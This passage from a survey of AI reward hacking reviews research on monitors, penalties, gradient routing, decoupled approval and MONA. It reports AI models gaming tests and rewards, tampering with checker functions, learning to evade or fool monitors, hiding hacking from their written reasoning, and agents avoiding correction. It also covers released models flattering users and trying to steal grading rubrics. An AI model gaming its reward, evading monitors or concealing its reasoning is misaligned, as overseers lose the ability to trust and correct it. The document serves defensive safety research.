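The penalty almost eliminates deletions, but the model now weakens the tests four times out of five. The monitor's flag rate falls from 76% to 8%, while the overall cheating rate falls only from 99% to 81%. A developer who relied on the monitor would greatly overestimate how well the penalty worked.

A larger penalty might help. If a flagged attempt earns −L instead of 0, weakening tests earns 0.9 − 0.1L on average, which is worse than honest work once L exceeds 6. But this assumes that the monitor never flags honest attempts. If it flags 5% of them, L has to exceed about 12. If it flags 10%, no penalty is large enough, because the penalty then lowers the average reward for honest work and for weakening tests by the same amount.

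Very large penalties also make it harder to learn the task. Algorithms that compare several attempts at the same problem often divide the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If five of 16 attempts pass, ten fail and one receives a penalty of 13, that penalty shrinks the difference between passing and failing to about a seventh of what it would otherwise be.

### Penalties on a task with a known loophole

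One team compared several interventions on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, using difficult programming problems. A function tested each solution, and the model could replace that function with its own, which is reward tampering. The prompt gave the function's name but didn't mention the loophole. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of responses. With the loophole open and no intervention, the model learned to cheat in every run, usually within 80 to 100 training steps. The trained models cheated on about 79% of test problems. On another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway.

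The researchers tried two ways of using a monitor. A penalty subtracted the full reward for a correct answer from flagged attempts, while screening left flagged attempts out of training altogether. They tested each with four sorts of monitor:

- a perfect monitor, which checked solutions against the full set of real tests
- the same monitor with some verdicts reversed at random, to make it 90% or 70% accurate
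- a probe, which looked for signs of cheating in the model's internal activity
- an AI judge, which read the model's response

The researchers ran each condition three times from different random starting points and compared the results with training in an environment with no loophole, where cheating stayed at about 0%.

Penalties from the perfect monitor and the probe also reduced cheating to about 0%. The probe's success is surprising because it was only about 80% accurate during training, while penalties from the 90% accurate monitor left an average cheating rate of 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected something that comes before cheating, so its penalties discouraged the behaviour earlier.

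The average of 15% came from one run in which cheating became common and two in which it didn't. Most runs in the experiment ended either with almost no cheating or with a rate of 40% to 60%. In the failed run, a few cheating attempts went undetected by the monitor and briefly raised the average reward for cheating above the average for all attempts, so training reinforced cheating. This can happen easily on hard problems, because a model that rarely succeeds honestly has a low average reward for cheating to exceed. Because a few undetected attempts can change the outcome of a run, three runs are too few to estimate how often a given penalty would fail.

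Screening was less reliable than a penalty. Even with the perfect monitor, cheating rose to 0.9%. That monitor flagged a response only if its solution failed the real tests, so the model could still earn reward for replacing the function and solving the problem correctly. It did this more often as training went on, and some cheating developed alongside it. A penalty discouraged cheating, and the model rarely developed the habit of replacing the function in correct solutions.

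The AI judge was about 50% accurate during training, mostly because it flagged honest attempts as cheating, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, whereas the model learned to cheat in two of the three screening runs. Both methods left the model noticeably worse at programming. Across all the monitors, lower accuracy was associated with worse programming, and at the same accuracy, penalties harmed programming slightly more than screening did. With the perfect monitor, the models programmed better than those trained without a loophole.

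The team also looked for signs that models had learned to exploit the monitors. In runs where cheating took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training, while in the other runs it fell only slightly or rose. In some of the runs where cheating took hold, the responses had also changed in ways that could make cheating harder to recognise. These results suggest that models may have learned to exploit the monitors, but accuracy could also have fallen because cheating became more common, if the monitors were worse at recognising cheating than honest work. The researchers considered the number of runs too small for a firm conclusion.

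### When the monitor has a blind spot

The artificially weakened monitors made their mistakes at random, so every kind of cheating was equally likely to be caught. Real monitors often miss some kinds of cheating much more than others. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such uneven detection. They trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returned both its solution and the function that checked it. The model could cheat by changing the problem or by tampering with the function in more than one way. The monitor caught every case of one kind of tampering and no other cheating.

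Without a penalty, the model learned to tamper in the detectable way on most attempts. The penalty eliminated this, but the model then learned to tamper in another way on about 26% of attempts, up from less than 2% before reinforcement learning. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The calculation above gives the same result, because a penalty has no effect on cheating that the monitor never catches.

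People could have noticed this more easily than the monitor. If a quarter of attempts involve the new kind of tampering, a random sample of ten has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer who understood what the checking function was supposed to do could recognise the tampering and add it to the monitor. This is much easier than finding a flaw that appears once in a million outputs, because training has already made the behaviour common. But someone has to read attempts that the monitor has passed.

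### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes discuss a shortcut there before taking it. A monitor can use this reasoning to spot shortcuts, and developers may be inclined to penalise what it finds. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had done this by accident, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning.

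According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the accident affected a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

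These figures allow a rough estimate of how much cheating the drop in terminology concealed. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned 89 and did not mention 11. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, there would be 126 by the end, of which the model mentioned 80 and did not mention 46. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The 61% fall is larger because it counts how often the terms appeared, and a model can mention the same hack several times or only once.

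In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop discussing hacking, but weaker evidence that it increased the hacking itself, since training on a flawed reward can do that without a penalty.

If a developer penalises a model for editing a test file, the model loses reward for the edit whatever it writes beforehand. If the developer instead penalises written plans to edit the file, the model can keep its reward by making the same edit without writing down the plan. OpenAI had found a similar pattern in 2025. When it penalised a model's reasoning, the model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer discussed cheating in its reasoning.

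A developer can also create this problem without meaning to penalise the reasoning. Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning to decide whether the model cheated, and the developer then penalises the whole attempt. If the monitor misses cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention, the model still gets more reward by leaving it out. The penalty's effect therefore depends on the evidence the monitor uses, whatever the developer meant to discourage. Dragan and Popa present the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Leaving the reasoning unpenalised also preserves it as evidence for people who investigate the model later.

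### Moving cheating into removable parameters

Ward and colleagues proposed using a monitor without reducing the model's reward. Their method, GRAFT, lets the model learn to cheat but is meant to confine that learning to parameters the developer can later delete. It builds on *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which uses different training data to update different parts of a network.

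The developer first freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new parameters, called adapters, to every layer. The "retain" adapter is meant to learn the task and the "forget" adapter is meant to learn the cheating. Both are active while the model attempts problems, and every attempt keeps its full reward, including those that the monitor flags. The monitor's verdict only determines which adapter learns from the attempt:

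update to retain adapter = unflagged attempts + 0 × flagged attempts

update to forget adapter = unflagged attempts + 2 × flagged attempts

Without routing, a flagged attempt would update both adapters, so doubling its effect on the forget adapter keeps the overall push towards that behaviour about the same. Without the doubling, the model would learn less from flagged attempts than from unflagged ones, and training would again favour cheating that the monitor misses.

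The algorithm reinforces attempts that score above average, so GRAFT also has to change how it calculates the average. Suppose two flagged cheats and one honest success each score 1, and an honest failure scores 0. The ordinary average is 0.75, so the honest success is only 0.25 above average while the failure is 0.75 below. The retain adapter would then learn mostly from the failure. GRAFT instead uses the average of the unflagged attempts, 0.5, so the success and the failure count equally.

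In parallel, the developer trains the model with only the retain adapter active, usually on a separate task without loopholes. This keeps the model working properly without the forget adapter. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

On the arithmetic puzzle, the model with both adapters tampered in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers removed the forget adapter, it cheated in any way on only about 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Its solve rate on a version of the puzzle without loopholes was also roughly 16 percentage points higher than before. When the researchers instead let both adapters learn from every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, which shows that most of the benefit came from the routing.

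They then gave the trained models programming problems that allowed cheating. The models trained with a penalty on the puzzle cheated on about 39% of these, compared with 11.5% for the model before reinforcement learning and 10% after GRAFT. Part of GRAFT's advantage may come from its separate loophole-free task, which used similar programming problems. Models trained on that task alone cheated slightly less and programmed better.

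### Cheating that the monitor missed

GRAFT's main promise is that it might also remove cheating that no monitor detects. It isn't obvious why it would, because unflagged cheating still earns reward and still updates the retain adapter. On the arithmetic puzzle, the undetectable kinds of cheating never became common. The model already earned full reward from detectable tampering, so it had little to gain from finding another method. The experiment therefore shows that GRAFT avoided teaching undetectable cheating, but not that GRAFT can remove it.

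Ward and colleagues found better evidence of removal when they trained a 135-million-parameter model in six very simple environments. In one, the model answered easy questions and earned extra reward for using any of four filler words, three of which the monitor could detect. Penalising detected cheating taught the model to use the fourth word consistently. In some of these environments, the model trained with GRAFT used undetectable cheats throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter suppressed those cheats too. The researchers had to combine GRAFT with a small amount of ordinary penalty training in these experiments because they struggled to design suitable loophole-free tasks for such a weak model.

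They suggest two explanations, but describe their evidence for both as limited. The first is that once the forget adapter has made cheating likely, the full model already assigns a high probability to an undetected cheat, so training on it produces only a small update. The second is that the forget adapter may contain features that are useful for cheating in general, so more of that update goes to it than to the retain adapter. If the forget adapter learns something too specific to the detected cheats, deleting it will not remove the undetected ones.

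The largest test used Qwen3-32B, which was trained to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks rather than by reinforcement learning. Half of the recordings contained cheating, but the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then gave the model 99 new tasks and explicitly told it to cheat. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated, whereas one trained only on honest recordings cheated about 30% of the time. Without the instruction to cheat, the cheating rate was below about 5% for most methods, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers trained only one model per method and chose the labelled recordings at random, which is easier to deal with than labels that consistently miss certain kinds of cheating.

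It is too early to know whether GRAFT would work for the systems developers release. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, gave them a single turn per task and used simple rules as monitors. An AI judge might make more complicated mistakes. Ward and colleagues also chose settings in which penalties were known to backfire, so the comparison doesn't show how often penalties backfire in practice.

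In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict updates to the directions in which the model moved during a short period of training on clean examples, and they use no monitor. In preliminary tests on a model with three billion parameters, the restriction substantially delayed cheating.

### When a penalty is the better choice

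Penalties work well when the monitor flags every kind of cheating the model is likely to discover, and flags it much more often than honest work. The penalty also has to be large enough that cheating earns less on average than honest attempts do, counting those that fail. Some tampering probably meets these conditions. If the model has no legitimate reason to change its test files, a simple comparison of the files before and after each attempt would catch every edit. Grading with a clean copy of the files, as in *OWE-Bench*, would often remove the incentive to edit them without any penalty.

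A penalty also has an advantage over GRAFT when cheating earns so much reward that the model stops trying anything else. GRAFT leaves the reward for cheating unchanged, so the model may never produce an honest attempt for the retain adapter to learn from. In a version of a sorting task where this happened, penalties gave slightly better results than GRAFT on the real task. Even when the model produces honest attempts, some of the useful skills it learns from them may end up in the forget adapter and be deleted along with the cheating.

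Ward and colleagues suggest that developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. It would make sense to base penalties on the monitors that are hardest to fool, such as a direct check of the test files, and to use the ones with suspected blind spots for routing.

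## Changing how feedback is collected and used

Better labels and penalties both rely on someone noticing bad behaviour. Another approach changes how training collects and uses feedback, so that a model gains nothing by tampering even when nobody notices. Most of this work comes from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind).

### Judging plans by the current reward function

An ordinary agent can gain by changing its reward function because it plans for the rewards it will actually receive. Everitt and colleagues analyse an alternative that they trace to Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. At each step, the agent predicts where its plans would lead and scores those futures with its current reward function. At time k, it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future times t instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Changing the function later doesn't raise the score, because the agent calculates it with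 the current function.

When the agent predicts its later behaviour, it may or may not account for how a change to its reward function would alter that behaviour. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the initial function wrongly rewards rocks and penalises the diamond, so gathering both rocks is worth 2 per step. An agent that accounts for the change predicts that it would swap the rocks for the diamond after visiting the user, and would collect all three objects after setting both parameters to +1. Its current function scores these outcomes at −1 and 1, so the agent leaves the parameter tiles alone, but it also avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. It has no incentive to corrupt its reward function but a strong incentive to prevent people from correcting it, which also counts as tampering under the designer's conditions.

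An agent can instead ignore later changes to its reward function. It then plans as though its current reward function would govern all its future actions, although this is false. Neither visiting the user nor stepping on a parameter tile changes the value of its plan, so it has no reason to seek out or avoid either. In the grid, its direct route leads past the user, who corrects the function. From then on, the agent plans with the corrected function and gathers diamonds. However, it doesn't protect its reward function from accidental changes, and would have stepped on a parameter tile if one had been on its route.

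Everitt and colleagues suggest that common learning algorithms may already differ in this way. Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming the best actions will follow, may ignore later changes, while some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may plan around them.

Both kinds of agent need a reward function that depends only on the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second condition fails if others can read the function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that plans around changes also needs the function to carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

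### Learning what the user intended

Other designs let an agent anticipate corrections without resisting them. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats the user's words and actions as evidence about it. If it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by stepping on the parameter tiles, because doing so provides no evidence about what the user wants.

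The designer has to specify how the evidence relates to the user's intentions, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this from experience. One proposal assumes that people act more or less rationally in pursuit of their goals, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with. If the designer gets the relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The agent also has an incentive to learn more about the user's wishes, which is usually desirable but could extend to interrogating the user by force.

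The designer can avoid specifying that relationship by having the agent use the reward function that a fixed, safe policy would have produced. In the grid, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Stepping on the tiles would change the actual function, but not the one that the safe policy would have produced.

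This design assumes that the agent can learn how corrections arise, and that they would arise in the same way under the safe policy. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made if the agent had followed the safe policy, such as one prompted by the agent's own mistake. Everitt and colleagues suggest safeguarding both designs by making the agent ignore future changes to the learning process itself, so that it has no reason to resist if the user replaces a process that has gone wrong.

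None of this stops an agent from falsifying the inputs to its reward function, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its lens. Everitt and colleagues consider a proposal by Hibbard to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. The pictures then don't increase the agent's reward, because it still has accurate beliefs about where the real diamond is. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, as the truthful reporter in the vault example had to.

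These results concern what an agent would do if it pursued a given objective. They don't show that training would produce such an agent, and Everitt and colleagues set that question aside. Language models usually aren't trained with any of these designs. Their training reinforces whatever behavior was rewarded, and the model never scores predicted futures with its current reward function.

### Learning about one state from another

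Suppose a robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The robot learns the shower's value only while standing in it, when the sensor is wrong. In their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if an agent in one state can learn about the value of another state. For example, someone could tell the robot the shower's value while the robot is in the kitchen. The robot could also learn from stories about showers, or by watching which room a person chooses to enter.

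Suppose there are two states, each truly worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them corrupts the feedback it receives there.

| Type of feedback | Received in state 1 | Received in state 2 | Possible true values of states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

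Either report could be the false one with ordinary feedback, but with decoupled feedback the two states give the same report, which could be false only if both states were corrupt.

More generally, suppose at most q states corrupt feedback. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true value of every state in finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. If three states corrupt feedback, for instance, seven reports are enough because at least four will be correct and agree. The agent's average regret then falls to zero over time.

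More feedback solves the problem here because it comes from different states, whereas more observations of the same kind did not help. The result assumes that corruption depends on the agent's state when it receives the feedback, and that most states are reliable. That is plausible for a faulty sensor. But raters with a shared misconception would make the same mistake whatever state the agent was in, so a majority vote wouldn't correct it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that errors in human evaluation probably need different assumptions. If every state could corrupt feedback in the same way, the agent would again be unable to tell true rewards from false ones.

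### Asking about an action the agent may not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a training algorithm based on decoupling. The agents learn from approval, a rating of a proposed action that already accounts for the action's long-term effects. Each agent therefore only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, without adding up future rewards.

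At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the current policy. The agent carries out one, a, and asks for approval of the other, k. Training then changes the policy's parameters in proportion to d × ∇log π(k|s), where s is the current state and d is the rating received. If carrying out a corrupts the rating, training applies the corrupted rating to k, which was drawn independently of a.

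One of the paper's examples has two actions. The honest action deserves an approval of 1 and the tampering action deserves 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives.

| Action carried out | Rating if the agent asks about honesty | Rating if the agent asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average, if the policy tampers half the time | 6 | 5 |

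An ordinary algorithm always gets feedback on the action it carries out, so it compares 1 for honesty with 10 for tampering and learns to tamper. The decoupled algorithm compares an average of 6 for honesty with 5 for tampering and learns to be honest. More frequent tampering inflates both averages by the same amount, so the average for honesty is always 1 point higher.

A single update can still reinforce tampering, as the rating of 10 does when the agent tampers and also asks about tampering. But when the agent is equally likely to pick either action, it is just as likely to tamper while asking about honesty, and the resulting rating of 11 reinforces honesty slightly more. In simulations of this example, the decoupled algorithm favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 95 of 100 runs, while the ordinary version did so in none.

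The two actions also have to stay independent over the whole of training. Uesato and colleagues built a second version on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The algorithm draws each pair of actions independently, but whenever the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Over a whole run, questions about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated ratings. With a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, 98% of runs mostly favoured the honest action, compared with only 15% without it.

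The proof requires tampering to shift the ratings of all actions by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own ratings. Suppose that honesty is normally rated 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to ratings of tampering and nothing to ratings of honesty. If the policy tampers with probability p, the average rating is 1 for honesty and 10p for tampering. Training favours honesty while the policy tampers less than 10% of the time, and favours tampering above that. This fits the team's suspicion that their method could still work if such actions are rare enough at first.

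This limitation is serious for chatbots because a rater has to read an answer to rate it, so a persuasive answer can raise its own rating even if the chatbot gave the user a different answer. Decoupling could help if a model edits a file of scores or puts its user in a generous mood, since either would raise all ratings. It would not help if the rated answer itself misleads the rater.

### Decoupled approval in REALab

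Uesato and colleagues also tested their algorithms in REALab, the simulated world in which the distance between two movable blocks encodes the feedback. Moving one block corrupted only the next reading, while moving the other corrupted all later ones. The agent could collect small apples worth 1 point each, and it could stand on a sensor to unlock a room with a large apple, which was worth 10 points and ended the episode. The team counted an episode as tampering if any reading was wrong by more than 10. A neural network trained on the true rewards stood in for a human overseer, and its feedback was not designed to discourage tampering.

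| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
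| Ordinary, with rewards that cannot be corrupted | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had no incentive to disturb the blocks but still did in 6% of episodes, so the best decoupled agent tampered no more often than an agent with no incentive to tamper.

Most of the improvement came from using approval and considering only one step at a time. The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Kumar and colleagues report that an approval agent without decoupling collected apples as intended until doing so brought it next to a block, which it then picked up and carried. It earned nothing extra for walking towards a distant block, so it didn't create opportunities to tamper, but it took those it came across. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

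The penalty failed in a way that resembles the later experiments on language models. The detector caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But a new agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues still recommend combining detection with decoupling, because decoupling removes the reward for tampering that the detector misses, and a penalty can discourage accidental damage. With incorruptible rewards, adding the detector cut accidental tampering from 6% to 2%.

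Decoupling isn't always necessary. On a second task, the team had trained the overseer to avoid tampering, and agents with ordinary approval tampered in only 1% of episodes.

These experiments used two runs for most methods and roughly 100 million steps of training, far more than people could rate. Earlier approval-based methods had learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the amount of feedback needed might come down. But decoupling makes the rater's job harder, because the rater has to imagine the results of an action the agent did not take.

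### Feedback on each step

With language models, researchers have more often changed which part of the work receives feedback. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on the steps of a solution, using a 70-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems.

A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate complete human solutions. But 19.8% of its correct answers had a mistake in the reasoning, compared with 11.4% for the imitating model. One solution gave the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the 19.8% and 11.4% figures are uncertain.

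Choosing among 96 attempts with a reward model trained on labels for each step reduced reasoning mistakes to 3.5%. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct did almost as well, at 4.4%. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other subjects, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user can lead to a better rating.

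They also argue that feedback on each step avoids an incentive to tamper. If a person rates each step separately, a step that changes the person's later preferences gets no credit for the higher ratings that follow. The mathematics experiments didn't test this. The argument also depends on the training algorithm, because ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards for later steps as well as its own.

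### Removing the reward for later consequences

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", combines feedback on individual steps with an algorithm that ignores later rewards. An ordinary agent chooses its action at step i to maximise r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) and so on, where γ discounts later rewards. A MONA agent maximises only r(i) + A(i), where A(i) is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

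MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get a high reward. Tampering often works this way. For example, an agent might disable a sensor first and benefit later. Farquhar and colleagues use the same sort of causal diagram as Everitt and colleagues to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

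One of their three test environments involves sensor tampering. An agent on a grid has to push one of two blocks into a hole. It earns 1 point for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can get both blocks into the hole and score twice.

Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward. Ordinary training reinforces it because it leads to an extra point later, but MONA credits it only with that step's reward and the overseer's approval. In the experiment, the approval came from a policy that did the task as intended, so blocking the camera had no value. *MONA*'s one-step agent did not learn to block the camera, while agents trained to look further ahead did. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) uses data released with the original study and reports reward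 hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% for MONA.

The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA got less reward but wrote better programs. The model's task included writing part of its own grader, so making that grader easy to satisfy is close to tampering.

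In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then based its decision only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training never triggered the monitor, but it learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English one, and its decisions depended on the difference. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

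In both environments, the two training methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted. This is good evidence that feedback on steps is not enough to prevent tampering if the algorithm still rewards an action for its consequences. However, each task had only two steps, and the researchers designed it so that cheating would earn more reward. In the programming task, they also had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it much.

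### What MONA costs

A MONA agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would probably not have discovered a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, that experts first took for a blunder. With perfect approval, MONA would produce the best possible policy. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well that expert would do from each position, so it can improve on imitation.

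One-step training loses more performance when the overseer's approval is poor. In the camera environment, the one-step agent did the task less reliably when the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates. Letting the agent look a few steps ahead restored its performance, and even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon let it do well without blocking the camera. But a developer who couldn't recognise the cheating would struggle to find that horizon.

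*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. In small pilot runs, the best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ideal overseer. The paper attributes the low rate to the agent not having learned enough, rather than to a new way of cheating. Still, because the agent so rarely did the task, the result is poor evidence that a practical version would be both safe and competent.

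In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers against using MONA on existing systems. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm, so better monitoring was worth trying first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers did not trust their monitor to catch them all.

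### Mistaken approval

All these methods need someone to judge correctly what is good. The designs that Everitt and colleagues analyse leave open how to specify a good reward function. The proofs for decoupled approval assume that the overseer's ratings are accurate. In the REALab experiments, the ratings were accurate because they came from a network trained on the true rewards.

MONA can tolerate some mistakes by the overseer. In the programming task, the overseer didn't consider how much the tests covered, but MONA still produced better programs. A likely reason is that the overseer was indifferent to coverage rather than opposed to it, so once later rewards no longer counted, the model gained nothing by writing narrow tests. If the overseer had preferred narrow tests, perhaps because they are easier to check, MONA would have taught the model to write them.

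A MONA agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current step, for example by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user. In the programming task, the model could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers recommend making steps small enough for people to evaluate, but this may be difficult for a coding agent that can write and run a long script in one action.

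Showing an overseer what happened next is an obvious way to improve its judgement, but it can bring back the original problem. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a separate, frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten application. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through tone. Asking better forecasters could fail in the same way. If an overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without revealing the cause, and the overseer would unknowingly approve the cheating.

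Evaluating actions carefully before they take effect avoids this, but training is then limited again by the judgment of human raters. If a rater ranks a command that discards error messages above the alternatives, decoupled approval and MONA will both train the agent to use it.

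## Cheating observed in released and pre-release models

When raters prefer bad answers, training on their ratings can result in a public product that gives such answers. OpenAI believes something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, after the company gave users' ratings a larger role in training.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

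OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An extra signal can have this effect even if the primary one stays the same. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer earns more reward once users' ratings make up more than a third of the total weight. Collecting more ratings would then only measure users' preference for that answer more precisely.

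OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was. OpenAI's account doesn't compare models trained with and without the new ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but we don't know how much.

The checks before release shared a weakness with the training, because both relied partly on users' ratings. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and their ratings and usage looked good, as one would expect from a model trained to get good ratings. The company's other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as wrong. The experts had noticed something that did not show up in users' ratings, which is an argument for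 finding better-informed raters rather than collecting more ratings.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI did not report whether these conversations changed users in ways that made their later ratings more favorable. Such a change would mean the flattery counted as tampering rather than gaming.

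*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more harmless example from the following year, when several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on the outputs of the old ones, which passed the tendency on. Correcting a reward signal may therefore come too late if developers have already used the outputs it shaped as training data.

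### Cheating on coding and research tests

By mid-2025, researchers had reported cheating by leading models, and Rogero collects many of the measurements that followed in 2026. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. The model tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric. In June, the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of software problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Days later, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's ability.

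These figures don't establish a trend. METR's 80% is the share of attempts in which the model tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded, while Cursor's 63% is a share of successes. The tasks also differed, and some made cheating much easier than others.

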